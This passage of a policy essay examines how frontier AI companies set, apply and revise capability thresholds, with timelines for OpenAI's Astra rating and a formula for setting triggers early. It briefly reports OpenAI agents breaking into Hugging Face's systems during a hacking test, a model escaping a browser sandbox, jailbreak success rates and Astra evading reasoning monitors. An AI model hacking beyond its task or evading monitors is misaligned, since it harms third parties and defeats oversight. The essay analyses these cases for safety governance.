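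Under the critique's forecast, this would leave roughly two years to prepare, until about May 2028. Progress since the critique suggests less time. If AI's time horizon starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach two months, or about 330 working hours, in about October 2027. METR would also struggle to measure a horizon that long.

OpenAI has a threshold below the "Critical" one in the table, called "High", for AI that helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. It expects to have made significant progress on safety by then, to be ready for "Critical". Google DeepMind also has a lower level, for AI that has sped up AI progress substantially, so that level can apply only after the acceleration has begun.

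All three companies judge their own models. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version of the framework an improvement but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgment. Anthropic's plan provides for the most outside scrutiny. If a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information, an external reviewer must see nearly all of the full report. The reviewer can publish objections but can't block a release.

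### Anthropic's first activation

Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, so it acted as though the model had.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, the company could release a model only if it was far enough below the capability thresholds or had the required safeguards. These safeguards include software that screens conversations for help with weapons, payments to people who find ways around the screening, and tighter security for the model.

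Acting on doubt makes a threshold apply earlier, which suits a danger that is hard to measure. But Anthropic treated doubt differently for AI research. The policy had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company wanted. It still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, which is close to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

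### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

GPT-6 Astra has been the most demanding test of a threshold so far. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
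| February | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High for cybersecurity |
| July | OpenAI agents taking a hacking test break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI pauses some training |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was not involved in the July incident |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
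| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 1 December | The UK AI Security Institute reports that its own tests support the rating |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the August announcement, reported that the company had paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the final rating. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, staff built a new test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

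The institute confirmed this in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Both models took over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute had not planted a way in, but the conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

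Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development, expanded its monitoring, and restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI accepted that the restriction would also delay some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

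After the Hugging Face incident, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if an AI breaking out and attacking another company was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI was treating its newest model as High at the time. One successful attack doesn't show that a model could break into *many* well-protected systems, even if the incident was "critical" in the everyday sense. OpenAI could have avoided much of the argument by publishing the number and kinds of systems it had in mind.

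The other complaint is that there was no announced period in which OpenAI's rule required a halt. The rule is to stop developing a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those were. OpenAI worked them out while Astra was under development, then announced the rating and the adequacy of the safeguards on the same day. It had, however, paused much of the work before it was obliged to, though partly because of the Hugging Face incident.

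It is also unclear whether the safeguards are good enough. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, and would then face the other layers of protection. One of those layers monitors the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information there and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to.

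### Whether the companies moved the lines

A company that writes its own thresholds can rewrite them when a model gets close. Several changes did come at convenient moments.

| Change | What happened around the same time | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: OpenAI allows for releasing a Critical model if a rival has already released a similar one | OpenAI expects its models to pose severe risks soon | Weaker consequence |
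| May 2025: Anthropic stops requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Eight days later, it activates ASL-3 | Easier safeguard |
| February 2026: Anthropic drops its threshold for entry-level research and its commitment to pause alone | Two weeks earlier, it had called that threshold increasingly difficult to rule out | Higher threshold, weaker consequence |
| April 2026: Google DeepMind adds lower thresholds for weapons and for AI that could evade oversight | No known crossing | Lower threshold |
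| July 2026: Anthropic decides that AI's help with research does not count unless progress as a whole speeds up | Three months later, METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has about doubled | Higher threshold |

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release anything above "medium" risk. That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change in policy was smaller than the labels suggest. OpenAI must meet conditions before it relaxes a safeguard to match a rival, including announcing that it is relaxing the safeguard and staying more protective than the rival.

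Anthropic's largest change was to its promise to pause. According to GovAI, the company had committed to stop developing and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It also remains free to pause for other reasons.

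The argument has some merit, because one company's pause does nothing about its rivals' models. But that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a promise that lapses when it becomes hard to keep is of little use to other people making plans. A statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", whose signers included Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker, listed the decision as one of its complaints (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026).

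Anthropic's other changes have more specific defences. It left insiders out of the security standard because it thought people were more likely to develop weapons by misusing a public model than by using a stolen one. It made the July change because it wanted to detect runaway self-improvement rather than steady progress. That change also made little difference to the next case, since METR found that the overall pace had increased. Anthropic has also added thresholds, such as one in March 2025 for AI that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons.

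OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened the consequences of crossing a threshold before they had to face them, but the record doesn't establish bad faith. OpenAI left its definition of Critical hacking ability unchanged and applied it to its own flagship model. One remedy would be a waiting period, under which a relaxed threshold would apply only to models whose training began after the change.

### When the warning comes too late

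A threshold gives useful warning only if crossing it leaves enough time to prepare the response before the danger arrives. If the family in the house example gave two months' notice on their flat only when the roof was on, six weeks before moving in, they would pay rent on the empty flat for at least two weeks.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests show how short the gap between capability milestones can be. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. Less than eight months later, in December, the institute reported that a model had beaten its hardest network. OpenAI had released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the actual gap was about five months. A government that waited for the report would have started to respond almost three months after the release.

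Legislation is much slower than that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals before the US Congress. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, but none is law.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
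| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Congress would have had to pass an act with the same delay by March 2025 for it to be in force when OpenAI released Astra. That was 13 months before a model beat even the small network, so any trigger based on that network would have come too late.

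OpenAI's own response was far quicker. It released Astra with new safeguards 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. But the response relied on work that began earlier. OpenAI had been building protections for High models since February and had tightened its training systems after the July incident.

OpenAI's two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical, also turned out to be close together. OpenAI released its first High model in February, and by August, about six months later, it could not rule out that a model had reached Critical. If the gap is similar for AI research, any safety measure that takes longer than six months has to be started before a model reaches High to be ready by Critical. This is only one case, and progress in hacking may not be a good guide to progress in AI research.

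### What needs a date

Some preparations must start before a capability threshold is reached. A regulator has to recruit evaluators before it can test anything, and companies need time to build data centres that can resist attacks by the best-equipped states. Researchers also choose projects partly by how long they have, since a five-year plan to make AI reliably safe is of little use if dangerous systems arrive in three. All of these people need to know when their work has to be finished.

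A safety plan might set its deadline as the point when AI is powerful enough that the safety problem must already be solved. People could argue for years about whether that point had passed. A precise milestone, such as "AI can do 99% of today's remote jobs", is easier to check, but using it as the deadline can make planning harder. The planner would then need another forecast of how the milestone relates to the original deadline. The milestone's date might also depend on irrelevant details, such as whether the law requires a human signature in the last 1% of jobs.

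Planners often need forecasters to estimate the chance that a danger will arrive early, which a median date such as "2040" does not give. Suppose that starting a preparation this year instead of next year costs an extra $50 million, and that being caught without it would cost $1 billion. Starting now is worthwhile if waiting would raise the chance of being caught unprepared by more than five percentage points, which can be true even if the danger will probably not arrive for a decade.

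With a trigger, nobody has to get the date right. A law that imposed strict limits on 1 January 2030 would come too late if progress was fast and would restrict harmless systems if it was slow. A trigger also imposes little burden if AI never reaches it. And it lets people with very different forecasts agree now on what they would do, while a fixed date would require them to agree on timing first.

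### Setting the trigger early

Planners can combine the two by working backwards from the danger. They estimate how quickly the relevant ability is growing, and set the trigger low enough that the response will be ready in time. If the ability doubles at a steady rate:

trigger level = danger level / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some respect when its time horizon reaches 2,000 hours. The table applies the formula to three responses. One month is about the time between OpenAI's first announcement about Astra and its release, 18 months is the delay in the SAFE AI Act, and the six months for recruiting evaluators is an assumption.

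| Response | Lead time | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards to a finished model | 1 month | 1,650 hours | 1,590 hours |
| Recruit and train evaluators | 6 months | 630 hours | 500 hours |
| Bring a new law into force | 18 months | 63 hours | 31 hours |

With a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, AI would reach the trigger for the law in about ten weeks at the slower doubling time, and has already passed it at the faster one. A small error in the expected pace hardly matters for a response that takes a month, but it halves the trigger for one that takes 18 months.

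The lead time should also include the wait for the next test. If evaluators test models only every six months, a model could cross the trigger the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. Adding six months to the 18 months lowers the trigger for the law to about 20 hours even at the slower pace, so Congress would again be late.

In its first safety policy, Anthropic planned to design its tests with a sixfold buffer in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so that they would give warning well before a model became dangerous. How long such a buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. In an example Anthropic uses elsewhere, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so a sixfold buffer would last nearly ten months. If progress were twice as fast, it would last about five. In 2024 the company reported that it had not designed its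 tests in one area around the buffer, and that it could not predict buffers with confidence using its techniques. It then dropped the fixed figure.

Google DeepMind's version is more flexible. The company sets "alert thresholds" a little below its main ones, to catch models that might cross a main threshold before the next full assessment, and can set them lower if progress speeds up. It can also raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if staff judge that the main threshold is still distant. This avoids needless alarms, but it also lets the company move the threshold after seeing the model's results.

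The earlier a trigger is set, the more likely the danger is to arrive much later than expected, or to arrive without the trigger being met. Planners can limit the disruption from false alarms by tying minor steps, such as recruitment and more frequent tests, to the early trigger and reserving drastic ones, such as a halt to training, for a later trigger.

Congress could also shorten the lead time by giving a new regulator its staff and powers by a fixed date, but leaving the strictest powers unused until a model passes a named test. With the slow work already done, the regulator could act within weeks of the test. A law could also impose its limits on a set date or when a model passes the test, whichever came first, to protect against a bad choice of either.

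OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier training run of this kind, so nobody would have to detect a threshold first. However, a requirement for every run can become routine paperwork, whereas crossing a threshold at least makes people stop and pay attention.

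### Three years of practice

Companies have used these policies since September 2023, and the thresholds have influenced some of their decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI both added costly safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed one, before they were sure that the policy required it.

It is much harder to tell whether the safeguards prevented any harm. Suppose they did nothing, and each release of a model at or near a threshold carried a 5% chance of disaster. Four such releases would still pass without a disaster about 81% of the time. A record without disasters is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards work. Better evidence would come from outside teams that tried to defeat the safeguards and published how often they succeeded.

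The activations so far have also concerned biological weapons and hacking, where a company can restrict what its customers do and continue its research. A threshold for automated AI research is different, because the safest response might be to slow the research that gives the company its lead. Anthropic, which has said it may cross this threshold soon, is likely to face that choice first. Its policy would then require more reporting, and possibly an outside review. It would require a delay only if Anthropic was clearly ahead, or if its close competitors all had strong safeguards that it had yet to match. The first condition probably doesn't hold, because OpenAI's best public model was roughly level with Anthropic's in November 2026.
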